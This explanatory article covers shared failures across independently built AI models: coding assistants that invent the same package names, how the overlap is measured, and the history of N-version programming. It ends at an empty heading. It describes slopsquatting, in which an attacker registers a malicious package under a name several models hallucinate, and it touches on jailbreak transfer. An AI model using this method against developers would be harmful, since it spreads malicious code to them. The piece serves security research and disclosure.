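# Failures shared by independent AI models: how they arise, how they are measured and how they are disclosed

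## What a shared failure is and what testing one model can show

A shared failure occurs when two or more separately built AI models fail on the same input or produce the same wrong output. Engineers who install a duplicate of a safety-critical program have long asked whether systems built by different people will fail at different times, as have security specialists who worry about one flaw reaching every computer on a network. The same question now applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because several companies sell models that do much the same work.

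Invented software names are a simple example of a shared failure. When a programmer asks a coding assistant for a script, the reply may include a command that installs a package, a ready-made piece of software, from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Sometimes no package of that name exists, because the model has made the name up. If five assistants make up the same name, an attacker who notices can register a malicious package under it, provided the registry permits the name. The install command then fetches the attacker's code, whichever of the five assistants the programmer uses. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, and the made-up name a hallucinated package name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran five models from four companies on the same set of almost 40,000 prompts and found 104 names that all five invented.

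Testing only one of those models would have given a useful failure rate. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions in its answers were hallucinated. But a name that only one model invents and a name that all five invent raise that rate equally, so the rate can't be used to tell which failures are shared.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People call two models independent when different organisations built them. In statistics, two models fail independently if knowing that one has failed on a randomly drawn input does not change the other's chance of failing on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates. Anyone can check from the outside whether different organisations built two models, but establishing that the models fail independently requires testing both on the same inputs.

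Engineers have often treated organisational independence as a substitute for statistical independence. Under IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, a verifier should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots, because both license the same model, adapt the same base model or train on the same public text. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common, including training data, model ancestry and the surrounding tools. Choosing a different vendor removes the overlap in the vendor's own training procedure and part of the overlap in ancestry, but usually not the overlap in training data.

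Models with nothing in common could still fail together, since some inputs are hard for all of them. Software researchers expressed this idea mathematically in the 1980s. Models from independent organisations can therefore fail together for at least two reasons, what they have in common and the difficulty of the inputs, and removing one does not remove the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system of several models is.

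The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an official assessment that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that when a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The report adds that even "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities", because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, which it calls model convergence. A hospital that runs two applications on one model can avoid the common fault by moving one application to another company's model. If the two models have converged, the move protects the hospital less than it might expect. The passage is cautiously worded ("may", "seem") and does not estimate how much protection is lost.

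### Rates, sets and overlaps

A model's *failure rate* is the share of test inputs on which it fails. Its *failure set* is the list of those inputs or, in studies of wrong outputs such as package names, the list of those outputs. The *overlap set* of several models contains the items that appear in all of their failure sets. The *universal set* is the overlap set of all the models in a study, so its size depends on which models the researchers included. Adding a model can only shrink the universal set or leave it unchanged.

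A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so researchers have to decide how often it must go wrong before they add the prompt to the failure set. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), for instance, uses a threshold of nine times in ten. Churilov drew one answer per prompt from each model, which takes less computation but makes the results depend more on chance.

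Failure rates give very little information about the overlap set. Suppose five models each fail on 5% of 40,000 prompts, which is 2,000 prompts per model. The five failure sets could be identical, so that all five models fail on the same 2,000 prompts. They could also have no prompt in common, since five separate sets of 2,000 fit easily into 40,000. If the failures were statistically independent, the expected number of prompts that all five models fail would be 40,000 × 0.05⁵ = 0.0125, or an average of one prompt per 80 test sets of this size.

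| How the five failure sets lie | Prompts on which all five fail | Prompts on which at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt is in more than one set | 0 | 10,000 |
| Statistically independent (expected numbers) | about 0.01 | about 9,050 |
| All five sets are identical | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Five testers, each testing one model, would report a 5% failure rate in every row, and the five models' failures add up to 10,000 in every row. The rows differ in how much those failures overlap. When the models fail on identical sets of prompts, fewer prompts cause any failure, but each of those prompts makes all five models fail.

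An overlap can be no larger than the smallest failure set. The failure rates guarantee some overlap only when they are very high, above 80% for five models with equal rates. No one would sell a coding assistant that failed so often, so for models in actual use the rates alone leave the lower limit at zero.

A common measure of overlap between two models is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). In the example, two statistically independent models would share about 100 prompts out of 3,900, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.026. A similarity of 0.2 on such a test would therefore be far above chance, even though it may look low. There is no equally simple chance level for invented names, because nobody can list all the names that a model might have made up.

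Jaccard similarity also hides whether one model's failures carry over to the other more often than the reverse. Suppose model A fails on 2,000 prompts, model B fails on 500, and 400 prompts are in both sets. The Jaccard similarity is 400 divided by 2,100, or 0.19. Yet a prompt that defeats B has an 80% chance of also defeating A, while a prompt that defeats A has only a 20% chance of also defeating B. These percentages describe *transfer*, which occurs when an attack developed on one model also works on another. The *attack success rate*, by contrast, is the share of attempts in which an attack makes one particular model fail. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that the attack success rate is the appropriate measure when an attacker targets each model separately, and transfer when the attacker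 relies on a single input for all of them.

The failure rates of individual models and pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are tested on four prompts, A, B, C and D. Each model fails on two prompts, and each pair of models has one failure in common. If the failure sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, all three models fail on A. If the sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, no prompt makes all three fail.

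Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this for three or more models and shows that the gap matters in practice. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, so relying on the pairwise figures would have underestimated the joint failures by a factor of about two and a half. Because the observed share rests on only 17 problems, its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

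### Who the overlap matters to

An attacker who exploits a shared failure can reach the users of several companies with the work of preparing one attack. In the package case, the attacker does not need to know which assistant a victim uses. Churilov puts the cost of querying the models at about $1,160 for a sweep of comparable scope, and registering a package is free. Even a small overlap set may be useful to an attacker, because a single popular name that all the models invent may be more useful than hundreds that only one model invents.

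A defender encounters this overlap when adding a second model to check the first. Suppose one model writes code and introduces a flaw in 5% of tasks, and a second model reviews the code and misses 10% of the flaws that testers have planted in it. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 0.5% of tasks in which a flaw gets through. Ghanem writes the true figure as this product plus a covariance, which is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. If the reviewer misses half of the writer's own flaws, a flaw gets through in 2.5% of tasks, five times the expected figure. Ghanem proposes this ratio as a measure of independence. It equals the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere, and a ratio of 1 means that the two models fail independently. The reviewer in this example is still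 worth having because it catches half of the writer's flaws, but it would be a mistake to plan on a rate of 0.5%.

The same limit applies to larger groups. A system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by majority vote or by sending each question to the model that seems best suited, cannot be right when every model is wrong. In Chen's mathematics test, this capped any such system at 94.8%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports similarly limited gains for programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting delivered less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination of models beat the best single one. Mixing different models still helped more than repeating the same one, which is a reason to keep mixing them and to measure the benefit rather than assume it.

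If one of the five companies trains its model to stop inventing a certain name, it protects only its own users. Users of the other models remain exposed, and any malicious package under that name stays in the registry. Churilov suggests that common training data and naming habits applied too broadly lead different companies' models to the same wrong name, and that further training at one company therefore cannot remove it. The repaired name also drops out of the universal set at once, because not every model invents it any more. The universal set can therefore shrink because one model improved, while the danger to users of the other models stays the same.

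### What a test of one model does well

A *single-model audit*, a test that examines one model and reports its failures or failure rate, is still the right test for many purposes. A company that wants to know whether its new model is safer than the last, or a customer who will only ever use one model, needs that model's failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a test can establish. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts of a certain kind, a test with 299 such prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem, so a clean result is evidence that the rate is below 1%. This evidence weakens quickly as the harm gets rarer. With 520 prompts, a clean result barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

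Kaur also stresses that a measured failure rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and how the testers draw their samples, as well as on the model. Two companies' published rates may therefore come from tests too different to compare, and comparing their failure sets is even harder. Rare shared failures are also easy to miss. If five models fail together on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of containing no such prompt, even if the testers run all five models and compare the results item by item.

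An audit can examine more than a model's responses to prompts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify a developer's safety claims using non-public material, including model internals, training processes and governance records. They want auditors to state how much assurance each audit gives and to treat its findings as out of date once the system has changed in important ways. An auditor with that access might learn, for example, that the developer trained its model on the outputs of another company's model. That would be a reason to suspect that the two models share failures, but someone would still have to run the other model on the same inputs to confirm it.

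Much of the information needed to measure shared failures often already exists. If two testers use the same prompts and scoring rule and keep the result for each prompt, anyone with both files can compute the overlap, but readers can't compute it if each tester publishes only an average. Churilov recommends that studies of several models report the intersection as a standard quantity. Publishing the number of shared failures is harmless, but publishing the list of prompts would save an attacker the work of finding them.

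Researchers who find such a list therefore use *coordinated disclosure*, which means privately telling those who can fix a flaw, and agreeing on timing, before making it public. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes the process for ordinary software, where a finder often deals with a single vendor. A shared failure involves several developers, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations that receive a report about an AI flaw do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately.

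## Package names that five coding models all invent

A command that installs a package from PyPI or npm contains little more than the package's name. The installer fetches whatever the registry holds under exactly that name, and the package can run its own code during installation. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, so a malicious package can reach software whose programmers never chose it.

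Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and Churilov notes that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Attackers exploited this long before language models could write code. In *typosquatting*, they register a name a letter or two different from a popular package's and wait for someone to mistype it. *Slopsquatting* relies on a model's mistake instead. The AI Incident Database credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

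A coding tool could look up each package before installing it, but this check no longer helps once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented names and ran it on small coding models' answers to 300 prompts. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A statistical classifier identified these, so some may be harmless, but a simple lookup would have accepted them all.

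### What researchers knew in 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python, and 14 of those models on tasks in JavaScript as well, collecting 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

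Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output, and by asking each model which packages its code or the task required. They ignored import statements because these name modules, the units that a program loads, and a module may have a different name from the package that supplies it. They compared the collected names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%.

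The invented mentions contained 205,474 different names, 81% of which came from only one model. This surprised Spracklen and colleagues, because their 16 models included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models, and models of one family presumably learn from much the same data. They concluded that invented names are generally specific to a model. However, the 81% figure is a poor guide to what users encounter, because it counts a name that one model invents once the same as a name that ten models invent often.

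Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the model repeated the name all ten times, and in 39% it never did. Many invented names are therefore a model's usual answer to a prompt. Making the models choose their most likely words more often slightly raised the rate of invented names.

An experiment by the security researcher Lanyado provides early evidence that people install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado asked four models from three companies 47,803 "how to" questions about five programming languages and found 215 invented names that all four produced. Lanyado then published an empty package under an invented Python name, and another under a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months the first package had over 30,000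 downloads that Lanyado considers authentic. Willison (2024) repeats that figure, but Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* quotes a news report that puts it at more than 15,000.

Even the lower figure shows that a package under an invented name can attract thousands of installations, but not how many of them a model caused. The invented name also belonged to a real command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tool comes inside a package with a different name, so a programmer could have guessed the wrong package name without a model's help. According to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), the Chinese technology company Alibaba had also copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. People who followed those instructions installed the test package without consulting a model.

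### Five models and one set of prompts

In April 2026 Churilov gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model answered 39,969 prompts once. Five answers are missing from the stored data, which leaves 199,840.

Churilov extracted package names from install commands and import statements, without asking the models to list the packages. The 2024 study relied mostly on such lists, so the rates from the two years are only roughly comparable.

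The first three versions of Churilov's paper compared the extracted names with package lists from 2025. For version 4, published in November 2026, Churilov ran two separate lookups of every candidate name in the live registries and repeated both at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups found nothing. If the lookups disagreed, Churilov classed the name as unknown and left it out of the results.

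More than six months had passed since the models gave their answers, and someone could have registered an invented name in the meantime. Churilov therefore compared the creation date of every existing package with the date of the answer. A name still counted as invented if the package was newer than the answer, but not if it was older, even where the model had made the name up and matched an unrelated package by chance. This rule removed 161 names. It also means the study misses lookalike packages of the kind that Raj and Sahu found.

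Before the lookups, Churilov removed false alarms: names that the registries' rules forbid, correct import statements, and code fragments that the extraction software had mistaken for names. Churilov also screened for modules that come with the programming language, but found none among the candidates.

In the results table, a mention is one reference to a package, and the last column shows how often a model declined to answer or returned no usable code.

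| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Invented mentions | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1,098 | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 1,407 | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 1,625 | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1,251 | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 982 | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The models are close together on both measures. All five per-mention rates fall between 3.59%, the rate of the best model in the 2024 study, and 5.2%, the average for commercial models in that study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with downloadable weights, does not stand out as open models did in 2024.

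Every model invented Python names more often than JavaScript names, at rates of 4.4% to 6.0% of mentions for Python and 1.7% to 2.9% for JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues (2024) had found the opposite, but Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) had already found higher rates for Python in *Importing Phantoms*, which tested 11 models. They suggest that registry size may play a part. npm held about 3.4 million packages at the time and PyPI about 605,000, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match an existing package. If so, part of the gap reflects how researchers count, because a name that matches an existing package is not counted as invented, even though a programmer who installs the wrong package has also received bad advice. Registry size cannot explain why the order changed, though, because npm was already much larger than PyPI at the time of the 2024 study.

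### From 127 names to 104

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 names that all five models invented. Version 4 reports 104, and most of the difference comes from import statements.

Raj and Sahu give an example of how a correct import can look like an error. A Python program loads the image-processing library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the package to install is called `opencv-python`. Software that treats every imported module name as a package name will search the registry for `cv2`. If it finds no package with that name, it reports that the model invented the package, even though the code was correct.

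This kind of error inflates a list of shared names much more than a list of all invented names. Models from different companies tend to write the same correct import statement, so if the software misreads it for one model, it will probably misread it for all of them. Correct imports made up 54 of the 2,299 Python names that Churilov originally suspected (about 2%), but 26 of the 121 that all five models shared (21%).

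Version 4 drops a name if it occurred only in import statements and a published table links the module to an existing package. A name stays if any model put it in an install command, because the installer would look for a package with exactly that name. The table covers about 1,157 modules, so some rarer correct imports probably remain in the data. Churilov expects most of these to be names that few of the models produced, in which case they would hardly affect the overlap set.

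The old total also contained a separate error. When Churilov reapplied the earlier method to the stored data, it produced 139 shared names, not 127.

| | PyPI | npm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared names in the earlier versions | 109 | 18 | 127 |
| Shared names in the stored data, by the earlier method | 121 | 18 | 139 |
| Correct import statements | −26 | 0 | −26 |
| Package existed before the answer | −3 | −2 | −5 |
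| Extraction error | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unknown | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Shared names in version 4 | 88 | 16 | 104 |

Churilov wrote a plan for these checks before starting them and logged 20 later changes to it. Churilov logged 13 of the changes, including the rule on import statements, before the first lookup, so the live results cannot have influenced that rule. Outsiders cannot verify the dates, because the plan and the log were in a private repository on Churilov's computer.

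The old figures still circulate. Churilov (2026) gave 127 shared names, 53 of which an attacker could register, in the programme of an open-source security conference on 6 October 2026. Three days later, 張 (2026) repeated both numbers in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese news report. Version 4, which appeared a month afterwards, replaces the figure of 127 but gives no new value for the 53.

### How much the five models have in common

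The corrected data contain 2,282 different invented names. All five models produced 104 of them, and exactly four models produced another 128.

The following comparison uses counts from Churilov's paper, which does not make the comparison itself. The 104 names that all five models invented are 4.6% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. On average, each of the 104 names occurred 26 times, while each of the others occurred fewer than twice.

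Some of this concentration is unavoidable, since a name that all five models invent must occur at least five times, but that minimum explains only 520 of the 2,699 mentions. The 2024 study found that 81% of invented names each came from only one model. The comparison shows that this finding offers limited reassurance, because a small number of shared names can still cause much of the exposure.

A tester with access to only one model could find some of the shared names by picking those it invents most often, but would miss others. Twelve of the 16 shared npm names occur only 61 times in total across the five models. Each name must occur at least once per model, so the minimum for twelve names is 60, and eleven of the twelve must have come up exactly once in each model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 different names, and a tester could not use its results alone to tell these twelve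 from the hundreds of others it rarely mentioned.

For pairs of models, Churilov reports Jaccard similarities from 0.173 to 0.342, with an average of 0.219. The closest pair is DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Together they invented 1,005 different names, 344 of which appeared on both lists, so their similarity is 344 ÷ 1,005 = 0.342. The shared fraction of each model's own list is higher. Counting the shared names in both lists, the two models invented an average of (1,005 + 344) ÷ 2, or about 675, names each, so on average about half of one model's names are also on the other's list. At the lowest similarity, 0.173, two lists of equal length would share about 30% of their names.

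Models from different companies can be more similar in the names they invent than models from the same company. The most similar pair comes from OpenAI and DeepSeek, an American and a Chinese developer, while the two Anthropic models have a similarity of only 0.176, the second lowest of the ten pairs. A customer who wanted two models with few invented names in common would have done better with the two Anthropic models than with the OpenAI and DeepSeek pair.

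### Which names an outsider could register

An attacker can exploit a shared name only if they can publish a package under it, and registries block some names even when no package uses them. On npm, for example, a name can begin with a *scope*, a prefix that belongs to one user or organisation, and only the owner can publish under it. Lanyado found many invented names for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, but some began with prefixes that the registry reserves for companies such as Microsoft and Google. Many of the invented names for Go, which has no central registry, pointed to web domains or user accounts that already had owners.

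Four of the 16 shared npm names are in the scope of Ember, a framework for building web applications, so an outsider can't register them. An outsider could register the other 12, according to Socket, a security company that reviewed Churilov's list. Those 12 names account for only 61 of the 209 mentions. The other 148 mentions are of the Ember names, which an attacker can't use.

The number of names open to registration on PyPI is less certain. PyPI prohibits some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. Its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names on the earlier list open to registration, but did not identify them. The earlier figure of 53 combined these 41 with the 12 on npm. Since then, 33 Python names have dropped off the list, and Churilov has not made a new estimate. If PyPI's rules are unchanged, between 8 and 41 of the remaining names could be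 registered, depending on how many of the 33 were among the 41. The PyPI names matter more than those on npm because they account for 2,490 of the 2,699 shared mentions.

Few people have registered the invented names that are available. Packages appeared under about 1% of all the invented names in the following six months.

### Why the models invent the same names

Coincidence can't account for an overlap this large. If each model had drawn 700 names at random from the 2,282 names in the data, about six names would have ended up in all five sets. Models can make up far more than 2,282 names, so coincidence would produce even fewer shared names.

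Churilov proposes two causes, which could both be at work. One is shared training text. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and companies that collect similar public text train their models on the same misleading references. Lanyado's test package fits this explanation well, since the tool and the package that contains it have different names. Alibaba's instructions show how a wrong install command can enter public text, and later models may learn it from there.

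The other proposed cause is that models apply naming conventions too broadly, and the Ember names are the clearest case. Ember's modules have names that look exactly like those of separate npm packages, but its developers ship them inside one main package. A model that has learned the usual pattern will try to install them separately.

No one has tested either explanation directly. Testing the first would require searching the companies' training data for the 104 names, and Krishna and colleagues note that this data was not available for any of the models they studied. Indirect evidence suggests that shared training text is not enough by itself. Two models from the same company probably have more training text in common than models from different companies, yet the two Anthropic models share comparatively few invented names. In the 2024 study, too, most names were invented by only one model,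 even though the sample included several model families. Spracklen and colleagues also checked whether models were recalling packages that had since disappeared from PyPI, and found that only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names had belonged to such packages.

The evidence that naming conventions produce shared names is strong for Ember but covers only four of the 104 names. None of the 88 Python names can have arisen in the same way, because PyPI has no scopes. Forty-nine of them, more than half, differ by a single character from a registered package name, which might mean that the models have learned the real name approximately and tidy it up in the same way. But PyPI has 857,000 names, so a short invented name will often be close to a real one by chance. Churilov doesn't report how many of the names invented by only one model are also one character away from a real name, which would help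 to judge between these explanations.

Invented names can also come from another programming language. In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Two models trained on code that uses the same JavaScript package could easily both recommend it to a Python programmer, even without a misleading tutorial in their training data.

Part of the overlap may also come from the difficulty of the prompts. About half of them came from descriptions of real packages. A model that does not remember the name of the package described may build one from the words of the prompt, and other models have the same words to work with. Invented names made up 4.8% to 5.4% of package mentions in answers to these description-based prompts and 2.3% to 3.1% in answers to Stack Overflow questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

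Churilov says that the high similarity between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini could reflect common training data or similar naming habits, and draws no conclusion about whether data passed from one developer to the other.

A developer can train its own model to invent fewer package names, but the model may become worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues trained one DeepSeek model further on examples without invented names, and its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. The share of standard programming problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. They did not report whether the model stopped inventing the names that other models also invent.

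### What the study leaves out

The figure of 104 applies to these five models in one week of April 2026. Smaller and older models, which many programmers run on their own computers, might share a different set of names. It is also unclear which DeepSeek model took part, because the company does not let users choose a fixed version and some of the model's responses during the test carried the label of a newer model.

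Reusing the 2024 prompts made the two studies easier to compare, but the prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Churilov thinks this would make the measured rates too low. Testing the models on new prompts would show whether the rates are too low because of this, and whether the models invent the same names for different tasks.

The 12 registrable npm names are especially subject to chance because each model answered each prompt only once and nearly all of the names occurred once per model. In the 2024 reruns, 39% of invented names never reappeared when researchers repeated the prompt. A second run of Churilov's test would therefore probably lose some of the 12 and gain some of the 128 names that only four models produced the first time. GPT-5.4-mini also gave many unusable answers, so it had fewer chances to invent a name, which may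 have kept other names out of the set.

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. Many programmers now use coding agents, which can run commands and search the web. These agents could check a name before installing it, or ask a second model. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether given packages were real, three of them were right more than 75% of the time, including about names from other models. They did not report separate results for names that several models invent, where a second model is presumably least likely to notice the mistake.

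Searching seems to help much more, if the agent does it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied a similar error, in which a model makes up the web address of a code repository. They tested one coding assistant with three models on five recent repositories. The address was wrong in 6.6% of cases when the assistant searched first and in 99.1% when it did not, and it skipped the search about a third of the time. When they queried six models from three companies directly, without search, all six gave some of the same wrong addresses. Most of the repositories were probably too new to be in the models' training data, so a shared naming habit is a more likely explanation for the overlap than shared training text.

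## Programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

Shared failures can arise without shared training text. Programmers who work separately make some of the same mistakes, and engineers studied this in the 1980s because they hoped to build safe systems on the assumption that the mistakes would be different.

In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. Identical copies would not help, since they would all contain the same mistakes. Engineers expected separately written versions to fail on different inputs, so that the majority would outvote any one mistake.

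If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, two or more of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Such low rates are very hard to establish directly by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program must run about 46,000 times without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed.

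### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Earlier experiments had either assumed that separately written programs fail independently or could not test this statistically. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test it, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write part of a simple anti-missile system. From a set of radar points, the program had to evaluate fifteen conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after a previous experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

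Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine each wrote a program. They were told not to discuss the work but could use any reference books, because two companies might also consult the same books. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program to avoid filtering out mistakes that the programs shared.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

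To test whether the versions failed independently, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the chance, assuming independence, that no version fails on a given input (P₀) and the chance that exactly one does (P₁). The chance that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. Knight and Leveson do not print the number of coincident failures this predicts, but their failure counts give about 127 in a million inputs. They observed 1,255, roughly ten times as many. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

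| Versions that failed together | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Failures shared by three or more versions are even stronger evidence against independence. They occurred on 704 inputs, whereas the same calculation predicts fewer than one.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common education at one of them does not explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees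 also counts. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 across all possible groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

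### Why separate work does not give independent failures

The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why this matters.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a version written by someone chosen at random from everyone who might have written the program fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee call this function an intensity, and later writers call it the difficulty of the input. The failure rate of an average version, p = E[θ], is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

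Now suppose two teams each develop a version without influencing each other. On a given input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². For an input drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)², or E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − p², which gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, two versions fail together with probability greater than p², even if the teams had nothing in common. If one version has failed, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

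Suppose θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of inputs. Two versions fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the 0.01² = 0.0001 expected if their failures were independent. Each further version multiplies this ratio by ten.

| Versions | All fail, if independent | All fail, if difficulty varies as above | Ratio |
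|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |

A majority vote among three such versions fails on 0.28% of inputs, compared with 1% for a single version and the 0.03% expected if the versions failed independently.

Rare failures are not necessarily independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but seventeen are needed. Voting can even make failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance of failing, and adding versions raises that chance further.

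The formula gives the average over all pairs of versions that might have been developed. A particular pair may share no failures, just as two tosses of a fair coin may both come up heads.

### Can different methods do better?

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. If one team has to use method A and the other method B, for instance different programming languages or ways of testing, each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both versions fail becomes

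P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if they tend to struggle with different ones. A negative covariance means that the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

If method B in the example above also has θ = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs, but a different tenth from method A's, a version written by A and a version written by B never fail together. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, the two versions fail together with probability 0.0005. This is half the probability for two versions written by the same method, but five times what it would be if the versions failed independently.

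This is difficult to use in practice. Littlewood and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the theory, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and suspect that the possibility may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. A method that fails in different places may also fail more often, which can cancel the benefit. For majority votes among three versions, there is no simple rule that mixing methods helps.

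### The critics

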